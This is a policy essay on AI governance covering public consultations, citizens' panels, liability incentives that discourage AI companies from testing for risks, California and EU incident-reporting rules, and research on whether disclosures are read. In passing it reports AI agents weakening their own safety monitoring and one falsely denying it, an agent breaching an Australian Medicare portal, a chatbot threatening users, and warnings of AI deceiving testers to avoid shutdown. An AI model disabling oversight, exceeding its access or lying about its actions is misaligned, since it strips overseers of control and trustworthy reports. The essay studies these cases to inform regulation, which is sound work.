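Many organisations say the United Nations should not concentrate on such dangers. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked it to address harms that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers who label data, "rather than hypothetical future risks". CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international network concerned with free expression and privacy, wanted the discussion of safety to move beyond nuclear and biological dangers (CCG and GNI, 2026). More than half of the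 written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and civil society groups sent the largest share. An organisation whose members can't get reliable internet access may reasonably write about that first. The form asked people to choose from preset themes and briefly explain their choice, which left little room for an unfamiliar argument.

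Some commenters did name the worst risks. According to the reader's recount, the African Union warned that AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down, and South Korea's government AI safety institute warned of tipping points after which regulation might come too late. MIRI, an American research institute, told the Trump administration in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that AI threatens humanity's existence. It added that its recommendations would be useful whatever officials thought about the risk of extinction.

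Other commenters adapt their language to their audience. Anthropic asked the same administration to require tests of powerful models if there was evidence that they posed critical national security risks. An official who cares mainly about competition with China might read this more willingly than a letter about extinction. But she might also conclude that the only danger is what foreign enemies could do with AI, and miss that a model could cause harm without anyone directing it to.

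### A duty to answer

Governments could require agencies to answer significant comments on requests for information, as they already must when making binding rules. Agencies would have to answer only the strongest argument against what they planned to do, not every comment. If this duty had applied in 2025, when the White House received about ten thousand comments on its AI Action Plan, it would have had to explain in the plan why it rejected the case for stronger copyright protection.

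California has shown that such answers are feasible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts, received more than 60 submissions on its draft. The final version summarises the criticism and explains how the group used it. No law required the group to do this, though it had far fewer comments to deal with than the White House and had asked mainly for the views of other experts.

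Officials who have to answer criticism may still read it unfairly. Having to justify their answers made experienced Danish councillors more biased, and an agency's lawyers might likewise become very good at explaining why every objection is wrong. It could help if someone outside the agency selected the strongest objection and if officials stated what evidence would change their minds. Neither idea has been tested in AI policy.

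A duty to answer could also encourage strategic ignorance. An agency that must respond to every serious objection may prefer to issue informal advice or consult a few companies in private. And because the duty applies only to what people write, it would not have drawn officials' attention to the dangers that the joint submission left out.

### Plainer questions

Shorter and plainer questions would probably bring in more people. The 2024 American request, with its 52 sub-questions, received 326 submissions, while the 2025 request, which asked broadly what the plan's priorities should be, received about 31 times as many. Much of that difference must come from the subject, though, because far more people care about AI and artists than about the release of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

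Plain wording could also change who responds. In Shepherd and Kay's study of economic news, a simple explanation attracted the people with the most at stake but put others off. A plain question about AI and jobs might attract more people whose jobs seem threatened, such as translators, and fewer whose work seems secure. A government could test this cheaply by sending plain and complex versions of a form to randomly chosen residents and comparing who replies and which harms they mention.

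Neither version would give a representative picture of public opinion. About 95 percent of the individuals who commented on the American plan wrote about copyright, but copyright can't be the main worry of 95 percent of Americans. If ten thousand people choose to comment, officials learn what those people think and may get facts that nobody else has. A random sample of a few hundred people would be a much better guide to what the country as a whole thinks.

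### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a small group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery and balanced by age, sex and background. They hear from and question experts who disagree, discuss the issue for several days and make recommendations. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) argues that people around the world want to be included in debates about AI. Panels could also reduce avoidance because the organisers choose what information members receive. A member who would never click on an article about AI risk still hears the cases for and against worrying about it.

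Two citizens' juries in England in 2019 produced findings that would have been new to an official who assumed that people always want an explanation from AI. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the wider population, who met for five days. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, who reported the results in 2021, asked them to choose between more accurate AI systems and systems that could better explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme.

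The juries don't show that panels overcome information avoidance, because nobody measured whether jurors would have declined the information if given the choice, and a trade-off between accuracy and explanation is not very frightening. Organisers could measure attention and recall by testing panel members on the evidence a week later, with equal numbers of questions about good and bad news.

People who dread the subject may also refuse to join a panel on it. Suppose a fifth of the public avoids bad news about AI, and an invitation mentioning AI risk attracts 2 percent of them and 4 percent of everyone else. Avoiders would then make up only 11 percent of the volunteers. Organisers could prevent this by inviting people to discuss an unnamed policy question and revealing the subject after they accept. Anyone could still withdraw, and if more people withdrew from a panel on AI risk than from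 one on road safety, the difference would be some of the most direct evidence of avoidance available.

The small number of people on panels, which critics object to, matters less than it seems for finding out what an informed public would think, but very small panels can miss some people's experiences. If one person in ten has had a particular bad experience with AI, a randomly chosen panel of 18 has a 15 percent chance of including nobody who has had it. For a panel of 60, the chance is about 0.2 percent. Panels also can't replace open comments, because a lottery is very unlikely to pick the one engineer who knows that a test was faked.

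Software may allow many more people to deliberate at once. Aaronson and Moreno describe an experiment in which groups of 75 people used an AI system to exchange ideas, and more than 80 percent felt "more heard" than in an ordinary chat room. No official was listening in either case, so the result does not show whether larger discussions would influence policy.

Governments can ignore a panel as easily as they can ignore comments. The English juries fared better because Britain's data protection regulator had helped to commission them while it was still developing its advice on explaining AI decisions. In its 2020 guidance, the regulator told organisations to consider the setting in which they used AI, as the jurors had. The White House, by contrast, had settled on AI dominance as its goal before it asked for comments. A panel that met after such a decision could give officials unwelcome information,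 but it would be much more likely to change policy if it met while they were still undecided and had already promised to answer its recommendations in public.

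## Do disclosure duties lead AI companies to investigate risks or to avoid finding them?

Officials can respond to a danger from AI only if someone has found it. For the most capable models, this is usually the developer, since outsiders seldom have enough access to test a model as thoroughly. A duty to disclose makes a company share what it knows about its models, but it may also discourage the company from looking for risks it would have to report.

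### When knowing costs more than not knowing

A duty to tell a regulator about dangers can discourage an AI company from looking for them, because a company that discovers nothing has nothing to report. The risk of lawsuits can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer suspects that a new model could help people break into hospital networks and proposes a month of tests. If the tests find nothing, the company will have spent money to learn that it can carry on as planned. If they find a danger, it must either delay the release to fix the model or release it anyway. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers can demand the test report and show a jury that the company knew, but they will have no report to demand if nobody ran the tests.

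In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, discourages AI developers from investigating new risks. Companies already have commercial reasons not to test, since bad results can damage their reputations. Liability adds to these because a record of a danger can help a victim prove that the product caused the injury. The record can also show that the company knew about the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that finds worrying evidence therefore has reason not to examine it closely or look for more.

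Makers of chemicals and cars face similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks the problem is worse in AI because American developers face little regulation of that kind. A few companies also have so much of the expertise needed to understand AI's risks that perhaps nobody else can investigate those risks if they don't.

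The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can keep logs, which might later be evidence that a criminal used it to plan an attack. As Ramakrishnan points out, publishing the model's weights is riskier but leaves less evidence. Anyone can then run the model in private, and a victim may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

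Making companies pay for any harm their models cause, however careful they were, could weaken the incentive to avoid finding risks, because a jury would have less need to ask what the company knew. Ramakrishnan replies that knowledge would still matter, because juries could award punitive damages. Evidence linking a model to an injury would also cost the company more, since it could no longer escape liability by showing that it had taken care.

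Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how the same incentive affects what companies write down. They quote 2016 legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email to his supervisor about a possible design fault may implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 California case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had exposed the weakness, and they helped the plaintiffs win punitive damages. The case might lead manufacturers to fix their fuel tanks or to run fewer crash tests.

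All this shows that companies have an incentive to avoid finding risks, but not that they act on it. Neither work documents an AI company that cancelled a test because of how a court might interpret the result, and Ramakrishnan relies mainly on the history of toxic substances and other dangerous products. He thinks it would be a mistake to assume that AI companies care only about money, but he sees no reason to think they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

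### When records protect a company

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough records lower a responsible developer's legal exposure. American courts decide whether a company was negligent by asking what a reasonable company would have done, which can be more than its competitors do. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

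A company that can show it followed a published standard has a better defence than one with no records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which suggests that developers plan how they would halt work on an unacceptably dangerous system. Kierans and colleagues believe that companies without such a plan may already be breaching their duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) also advises developers to take substantial precautions, because these reduce both the chance of an injury and the chance that a court will find the developer careless.

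Companies do use their tests as a legal defense. In Raine v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI replied that it had thoroughly tested the model involved, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It could not have made this defense if it had never run the tests. But a failed test helps a company only if the company then acted on the failure. Another complaint, which Ramakrishnan also cites, alleges that Microsoft approved the same model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short.

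Kierans and colleagues' best evidence comes from nuclear power. Research by Decker and Rauhut with judges, lawyers and insurers found that comprehensive records of how an operator manages risk can considerably reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But nuclear operators need a licence and have to admit inspectors, so they can't avoid learning about risks as freely as AI companies can. Even so, Juraku and Sugawara found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, while operators kept following formal procedures.

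Both sides can be right, because records help a company that acts on what it finds and hurt one that doesn't. A company deciding whether to test doesn't yet know whether it will act on the results, since that depends on how much time and money a repair would take. If most dangers are easy to fix, the company gains by finding them. If a repair might take a year while competitors release their own models, a test could leave the company to choose between a ruinous delay and releasing the model despite a document that would be devastating in court.

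### What wilful blindness catches

Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court set two conditions for this wilful blindness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer. It hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied the design. The court ruled that the company was wilfully blind to the infringement, which counted as knowing about it.

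The manager in the earlier example cancelled a weapons-making test to avoid having to report the result, which was a deliberate step to avoid knowing it. She would probably meet the other condition too if her safety team had told her that the model almost certainly helped with weapons-making. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that such findings could become more common as companies use AI to search their own records. An executive could once say that finding a fact would have taken archivists months. If a search would have taken milliseconds, the decision not to run it looks much more deliberate. Courts have not yet adopted this proposal about how the law might develop.

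The doctrine of wilful blindness does not cover a mere failure to inquire. A company that never thought to test whether its model deceives people has taken no deliberate step to avoid the answer. A company that did think of it may still not meet the requirement that it believed the danger was highly probable, because many of the worst dangers seem unlikely to the people building the models. A 5 percent chance that a model could help cause a mass killing is easily enough to justify a test, but it is not a high probability. The doctrine therefore works best when a company is already nearly sure of a danger and has the least to learn from a test.

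A company's liability can also depend on who inside it had the suspicion. Perrier explains that some courts treat a company as knowing what the people who direct it know, while others combine what different employees know. Suppose a junior engineer suspects a danger, and an executive who is unaware of her suspicion cancels her test. Under the first approach, the company may escape liability, so a company could protect itself by keeping suspicions from the people who make decisions.

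Negligence law fills some of this gap, since a company can be negligent for failing to run a test that a reasonable company would have run, even if it suspected nothing. But the victim must usually also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement. One influential ruling let a jury infer causation when a careless act had raised the risk of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. Ignorance is therefore far from a complete defence, but a company can still face less liability if it did not know about a risk than if it did.

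### What company filings leave out

Researchers know more about what companies tell the public than about what companies choose to learn. Companies that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and counted an incident as missed if its type appeared in neither filing.

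| Kind of incident | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Systems that fail, make errors or suffer attacks | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| All incidents | 50% |
| Harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 98% |

Investors' concerns explain much of this pattern. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet did not disclose such a risk in its filings before or after. The changes hurt the outlets but may not have cost Alphabet's shareholders any money.

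Fraud fits this explanation less well, because it would seem to threaten the companies too. But in most of these incidents, someone else had misused the company's system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. The law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so a company could know about the fraud and still see little reason to tell investors about it.

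Company size may also explain some missing disclosures. Amazon's filings had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of 150 cases where its AI systems injured workers or failed users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in so large a company. Across all companies, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that filings had not disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Some companies may therefore have failed to disclose risks earlier because they had barely begun to think about AI.

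A filing doesn't prove whether a company investigated a risk. A company that leaves a risk out may have known about it and either kept quiet or judged it unimportant. A company can also mention a risk without having looked into it, because a general sentence about AI going wrong is easy to write and protects the company against investors who might later say it had not warned them. After incidents of a type the company had already disclosed, 45 percent of the next filings left the passage unchanged and 44 percent revised it without adding anything about that risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

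*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond financial filings to reports, policies and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Among the top 100, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 62 percent, plus or minus about 8 points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent mentioned discrimination and 15 percent mentioned AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, although the sample included only about a dozen such developers.

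Companies may be working on AI risks that they don't disclose. Among the top 100 companies in Saeri and colleagues' sample, 68 acknowledged an AI risk but 71 described measures to reduce AI risks, so at least three were working on risks they never named. The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange when Saeri and colleagues drew it in December 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise had no filings from OpenAI, although databases link it to more incidents than any company in their study except Alphabet.

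Disclosure duties have changed companies' behaviour in other industries. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent relative to European ones after the government made them publish the figures, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But a mine operator can hardly avoid learning about injuries, and a company can work out its emissions from its fuel bills, whereas an AI developer can remain ignorant of what its model can do by not testing it.

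### What California and the European Union require

California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them in August 2026.

| | California | European Union |
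|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Death or injury after it loses control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with one; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes catastrophe more likely | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
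| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that sign a voluntary code of practice |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

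These reports are confidential, so they should damage a company's reputation less than a public announcement would. That gives companies less reason to avoid learning about incidents. But journalists and campaigners, who might have raised the alarm, never see the reports.

The incident rules give companies little reason to avoid testing a model before release, because most of them apply only once somebody has suffered harm. California's rule on deception also excludes anything a model does in a test designed to provoke deception, so a successful test doesn't create an incident. After release, companies have more reason to avoid looking for incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, and a company that never reads the logs of how its model behaves in ordinary use may never discover one.

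The EU and California have tried to prevent companies from avoiding bad findings by requiring them to investigate risks. The EU's required assessments include trying to make models misbehave, and California requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish and to summarise the results. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the rules largely leave companies to decide how to assess the risks. A company could therefore comply by asking its model easy questions. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts do not agree on what those are.

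A one-million-dollar penalty is small for a company that spends billions on computing, and paying it could easily cost less than postponing a release, but a penalty of three percent of worldwide turnover would hurt any company.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most dated from May or June. A few days later, OpenAI described two more recent cases, covered in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

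The disclosures are good evidence that OpenAI investigates some of its failures, though they can't show which ones it decided not to investigate. To find these cases, somebody had to check that the monitoring was still working and compare the agent's denial with what it had done. A company that wanted to know as little as possible would hardly have done this, let alone published the results.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

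A three-month delay could have several explanations. If OpenAI's staff knew about the breach in June and said nothing, the company was withholding information. If they saw signs that something was wrong and chose not to look into them, it was avoiding information. If the breach sat unnoticed among millions of records of its agents' activity, the company was doing neither. We can't tell from the dates alone which of these happened. An investigator would need to know when an employee first saw evidence of the breach, and whether anyone proposed searching the agents' earlier activity and was refused.

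Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat, its AI search assistant, is a clearer case of withholding. In 2023, users found that the assistant sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Casper and colleagues describe how Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The assistant's behavior was already public, and Microsoft was in a position to know what had caused it, so the company could have given the explanation that the public lacked.

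Withholding known risks and avoiding finding them call for different rules. A reporting deadline puts pressure on a company that is withholding what it knows, but not on one that is avoiding the facts, because the deadline starts only once the company has something to report. To address avoidance, a government would need to require companies to look for problems, for example by keeping records of what their agents do on other people's systems and checking those records every week.

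Neither the Californian nor the European rules would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. It seems to have injured nobody, so it would probably have fallen below California's threshold, and the portal was outside the EU. Even if one of these laws had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell Californian or EU officials, not the government whose portal its agent had entered.

### When would a company test?

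A small example shows how different rules change a company's decision to test. The company is about to release a model that has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Half of such flaws would cost $5 million to fix and the other half $40 million. A thorough test costs $0.5 million and always finds the flaw. The company expects to pay an average of $20 million in damages if it releases a flawed model unknowingly, and $60 million if it does so knowingly, because a jury would punish it.

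Without a test, the company's expected cost is a tenth of $20 million, or $2 million. With a test, it would fix any flaw it found, since even the expensive repair costs less than $60 million. Its expected cost is then

0.5 + (0.05 × 5) + (0.05 × 40) = 2.75

The company is better off not testing. It would refuse even a free test, because its expected cost would still be $2.25 million, more than if it did not test. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker does not apply here, because the jury reacts to what the company knew.

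If damages were $20 million whether or not the company knew about a flaw, it would choose to test, fix the flaws that are cheap to fix and release models with the expensive ones, at an expected cost of $1.75 million. The extra damages for knowing therefore deter it from testing, but they are also its only reason to fix an expensive flaw that it has found.

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies only if the company thinks a flaw is highly probable, so at a 10 percent chance it would not give the company a reason to test. If the chance were 60 percent and a court would treat the company as having known about the flaw, skipping the test would cost the company $36 million, while testing would cost only $14 million.

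The table compares the remedies and adds the option of a token test, which costs $0.1 million and finds nothing. I assume a company expects to lose $1 million in fines if it skips a test that the law requires. The penalty for not looking raises damages from $20 million to $30 million for a company that did no proper test. The safe harbour keeps damages at $20 million for a company that promptly reports a flaw to the regulator.

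| Rule | No test | Token test | Thorough test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.75 | No test |
| Required test, company picks the method | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.75 | Token test |
| Required test by an outside evaluator | 3.0 | Not available | 2.75 | Thorough test, fixes every flaw |
| Penalty for not looking | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.75 | Thorough test, fixes every flaw |
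| Safe harbour for prompt reports | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.75 | Thorough test, fixes only cheap flaws |

As a remedy, Casper and colleagues favour required tests and documentation that outsiders can examine. They propose 15 rules that would produce evidence without forbidding any kind of model, and argue that uncertainty about AI's dangers is a reason to adopt such rules sooner. Critics worry that the evidence could lead to stricter regulation or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is how a democracy should work. That is a good reply to the critics, but a company that fears the evidence will be used against it has a motive to choose a token test. One of their proposals would partly guard against this by letting courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its competitors.

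Outside evaluators take the choice of method away from the company only if they are independent, and at present many are not. Ramakrishnan notes that leading evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and that former employees of those developers founded many of the evaluation organisations and may still own shares in their old companies. An evaluator that the company can drop has reason to be lenient. Outside evaluation would work much better if the law guaranteed access and someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

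Penalties for failing to investigate raise the cost of ignorance directly. In the example, the company begins to test once damages for ignorance rise above $27.5 million. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers who harm someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such incidents, or had not employed independent evaluators. Courts would still have to distinguish token tests from proper ones. If they accepted a token test as proper, it would again be the cheapest choice, at $2.1 million.

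No such penalty works if the harm costs more than the company can pay. A developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars goes bankrupt whether it causes one trillion dollars of damage or five, so the threat of higher damages no longer affects its choices. Ramakrishnan proposes making directors and senior managers personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not employed independent evaluators. But he doubts that any change to liability law would be enough, and he wants the law to require investigation before anyone suffers harm. In 2024 he argued that such regulation might be premature, but he has changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

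Insurance could reward testing earlier than a court would. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers run or require evaluations of AI agents and use the scores to set prices. In the example, a discount of more than $0.75 million for a thorough test would change the company's decision. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which would profit from such a market. According to the paper, most of the risk now falls under policies that do not mention AI, so a company's premium hardly depends on whether it tests.

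A safe harbour makes it less risky for a company to know about a problem. Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for American aviation. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or aircraft accidents.

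In the example, the safe harbour leads the company to test, but also lets it release models with flaws that it has reported and not repaired. If the regulator responded to each report by ordering the $40 million repair, the cost of testing would return to $2.75 million and the company would stop testing. A regulator that offers only leniency therefore has to be lenient about the worst flaws, or it will stop receiving reports of them.

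Combining the safe harbour with a penalty for not looking would solve this problem. Skipping the test would then cost the company $3 million, so it would still prefer to test even if the regulator ordered every repair. For incidents after release, such as the Medicare breach, a government could likewise treat a company leniently if it reported within days, and much more severely if its own logs had contained the evidence and nobody had checked them.

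## What kind of disclosure do people read and act on?

A company may investigate a danger and report it honestly, but the report does little good if nobody reads it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that legally required disclosures usually fail for this reason.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider looked at laws that require lenders, doctors, shops and others to give people standard information before they make a decision, and found plenty of evidence that people ignore it. In one study, about one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms of an online sale, and those who did typically spent 29 seconds on a page of more than 2,000 words. One company put a clause in its software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

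People often fail to understand disclosures even when someone makes sure they receive them. In one study, researchers told patients how their health plans paid doctors, since the payments could influence treatment. They sent letters, followed up by telephone, repeated the main points and asked quiz questions. Most patients still answered no more than half of the questions correctly.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) think disclosure fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and people must read, understand and use it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they conclude that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". For example, public report cards made some hospitals and doctors reluctant to treat very sick patients. If a government ranked AI developers by their number of incidents,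 the developers might similarly drop the customers most likely to report one.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The professors do discuss one partial success. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell in the United States after the government required nutrition labels, although people may already have been turning away from fatty food.

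Their evidence also comes mostly from ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a cancer treatment. An official who oversees AI is paid to read reports and can become good at it. She is less likely than a borrower to struggle with length or jargon, but she may have more reason to avoid what a report contains.

### Disclosure that works without many readers

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes successful disclosure as a cycle. People notice the new information, consider it and act on it. The company then notices their response, considers it and changes its conduct. If each of these six steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, the cycle would succeed only about 26 percent of the time.

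Hygiene grades changed the behaviour of both diners and restaurants in Los Angeles County. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Fung and colleagues attribute this to information that fitted into people's routines, since diners saw a simple grade when they were choosing where to eat.

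Disclosure was harder to make work in hospitals. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. According to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, its committee hoped to halve errors within five years, partly by making hospitals report serious ones publicly. Five years later, Fung and colleagues judged that the states' reporting systems had not worked. The rules were hard to enforce because few people were present when errors happened and it took expert investigation to tell an error from bad luck. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and kept asking their doctors and families for advice.

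AI incidents are more like hospital errors than dirty restaurant kitchens, because only an expert can tell whether an AI agent disobeyed an instruction or misunderstood it, and often only the company has the records. Grading AI companies the way inspectors grade restaurants would also require agreement on what to measure. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed measure exists. A ban may therefore work better than any report for some dangers from AI.

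Disclosure can also change a company's behaviour before anyone reads it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution when they had to publish the figures, before the press or public had responded. Fast-food chains in places with calorie-labelling laws added healthier main dishes, although most studies found that customers hardly responded to the labels. But the average main dish at these chains did not improve relative to chains elsewhere, because their most fattening dishes became even more fattening.

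Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies feel guilty about what they disclose or overestimate how closely the public is watching. They wonder whether the effect will last once companies realise that few people read the disclosures. An AI developer could quickly find this out by counting visits to its safety pages.

Disclosure can even make conduct worse. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people imagined advising someone on how many jelly beans were in a jar, and earning a $50 bonus if that person guessed too high. They thought exaggerating was less unethical when the other person knew about the bonus. A developer that has published a warning about its model may likewise feel that customers have accepted the risk, and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

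Some of these effects should survive even if officials and the public actively avoid the content. The telltale heart effect can occur without any readers, as long as the company expects some. Disclosure can also work through intermediaries, such as journalists and campaign groups, if only a few of them read it. An American rule on hazardous chemicals in workplaces seems to influence employers more than workers, and it has more effect where a union can interpret the information. But an intermediary who finds a danger still has to get a response from someone with power. If that person would rather not know, the intermediary must ensure that ignoring the danger has consequences for her.

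Simpler language helps most when readers are short of time. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some older Americans received a letter comparing what different Medicare drug plans would cost them personally. Of the recipients, 28 percent switched plans, compared with 17 percent of the others, and the letter reduced predicted costs by an average of about $100 a year. But few people dread learning that they could save money, so the result may not apply to information that people avoid because they dread it.

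### Calorie labels that diners would rather not see

Researchers have used calorie labels, which are easy to vary and contain mildly unwelcome news, to test ways to reduce information avoidance. In *Strategic ignorance of health risk* (Nordström, Thunström and colleagues, 2023), adults in Copenhagen could learn the calorie content of a meal before eating it, and 46 percent chose not to.

The simplest remedy is to show people the information by default, so that they have to make an effort to avoid it. In the meal experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, diners who were automatically given the calorie count ate less than diners who had turned it down. This comparison probably overstates the default's effect, because people who turn down a calorie count may have been planning a large meal anyway. A fairer test would compare everyone who received the count automatically with everyone who had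 a choice.

In 2008, New York City began requiring chain restaurants to print calorie counts on their menus, so that customers would see them by default. *Consumer purchasing patterns in response to calorie labeling legislation* reports a survey of 440 adults at fast-food restaurants, in which 44.5 percent had not noticed the counts, 41 percent had noticed but not used them, and 14.5 percent had used them. Only about a quarter of those who noticed the counts used them. Those who did not notice may have been avoiding the counts, or may have been paying attention to something else, such as prices.

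People seem slightly more likely to act on a disclosure when it includes an explanation. A meta-analysis described in *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* found that calorie numbers alone had no clear effect on what people chose. When menus also helped people interpret the numbers, they chose 67 fewer calories on average, about as many as in an egg. But *The Way Calories Are Displayed on Restaurant Menus*, an online experiment, suggests that how calories are displayed may make no difference to how much people eat.

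Nesta, a British innovation charity, had people order from a simulated takeaway app with one of seven calorie label designs or no labels. All seven designs reduced the calories people bought, five of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest reduction came from the design with a button to show or hide the labels. According to Nesta's *Promoting lower calorie options on food delivery apps through calorie labels*, people given this button bought fewer calories even if they left the labels hidden or hid them, though the researchers did not test every such difference for significance. They think the button itself may have reminded people about calories. If so, offering people a visible choice can help even when they refuse the information. The orders were simulated, however, so nobody paid for the food or ate it.

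Before offering people information, researchers can also try to make them more willing to look at it. Capitán, Thunström and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the labels*, call this a pre-nudge. In their large laboratory experiment, one pre-nudge aimed to make people feel more able to control what they eat, and another stressed the long-term health risks of overeating. Both reduced avoidance of calorie information. The first result fits the idea that people face bad news more readily when they can act on it. The second is more surprising, because it means a reminder of danger can also make people want to know more.

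Self-affirmation, in which people write about a value or quality that matters to them, is meant to make a threat to one part of their lives easier to face. In three experiments published in 2012, the psychologists Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd offered people an estimate of their risk of an invented disease. Those who had first done this exercise were less likely to refuse the estimate. The exercise also removed the extra reluctance people felt when a bad result would require them to do something unpleasant or when the disease had no treatment. Both conditions are common in AI policy, but a ministry seems unlikely to ask its officials to write about their values before they read a disclosure.

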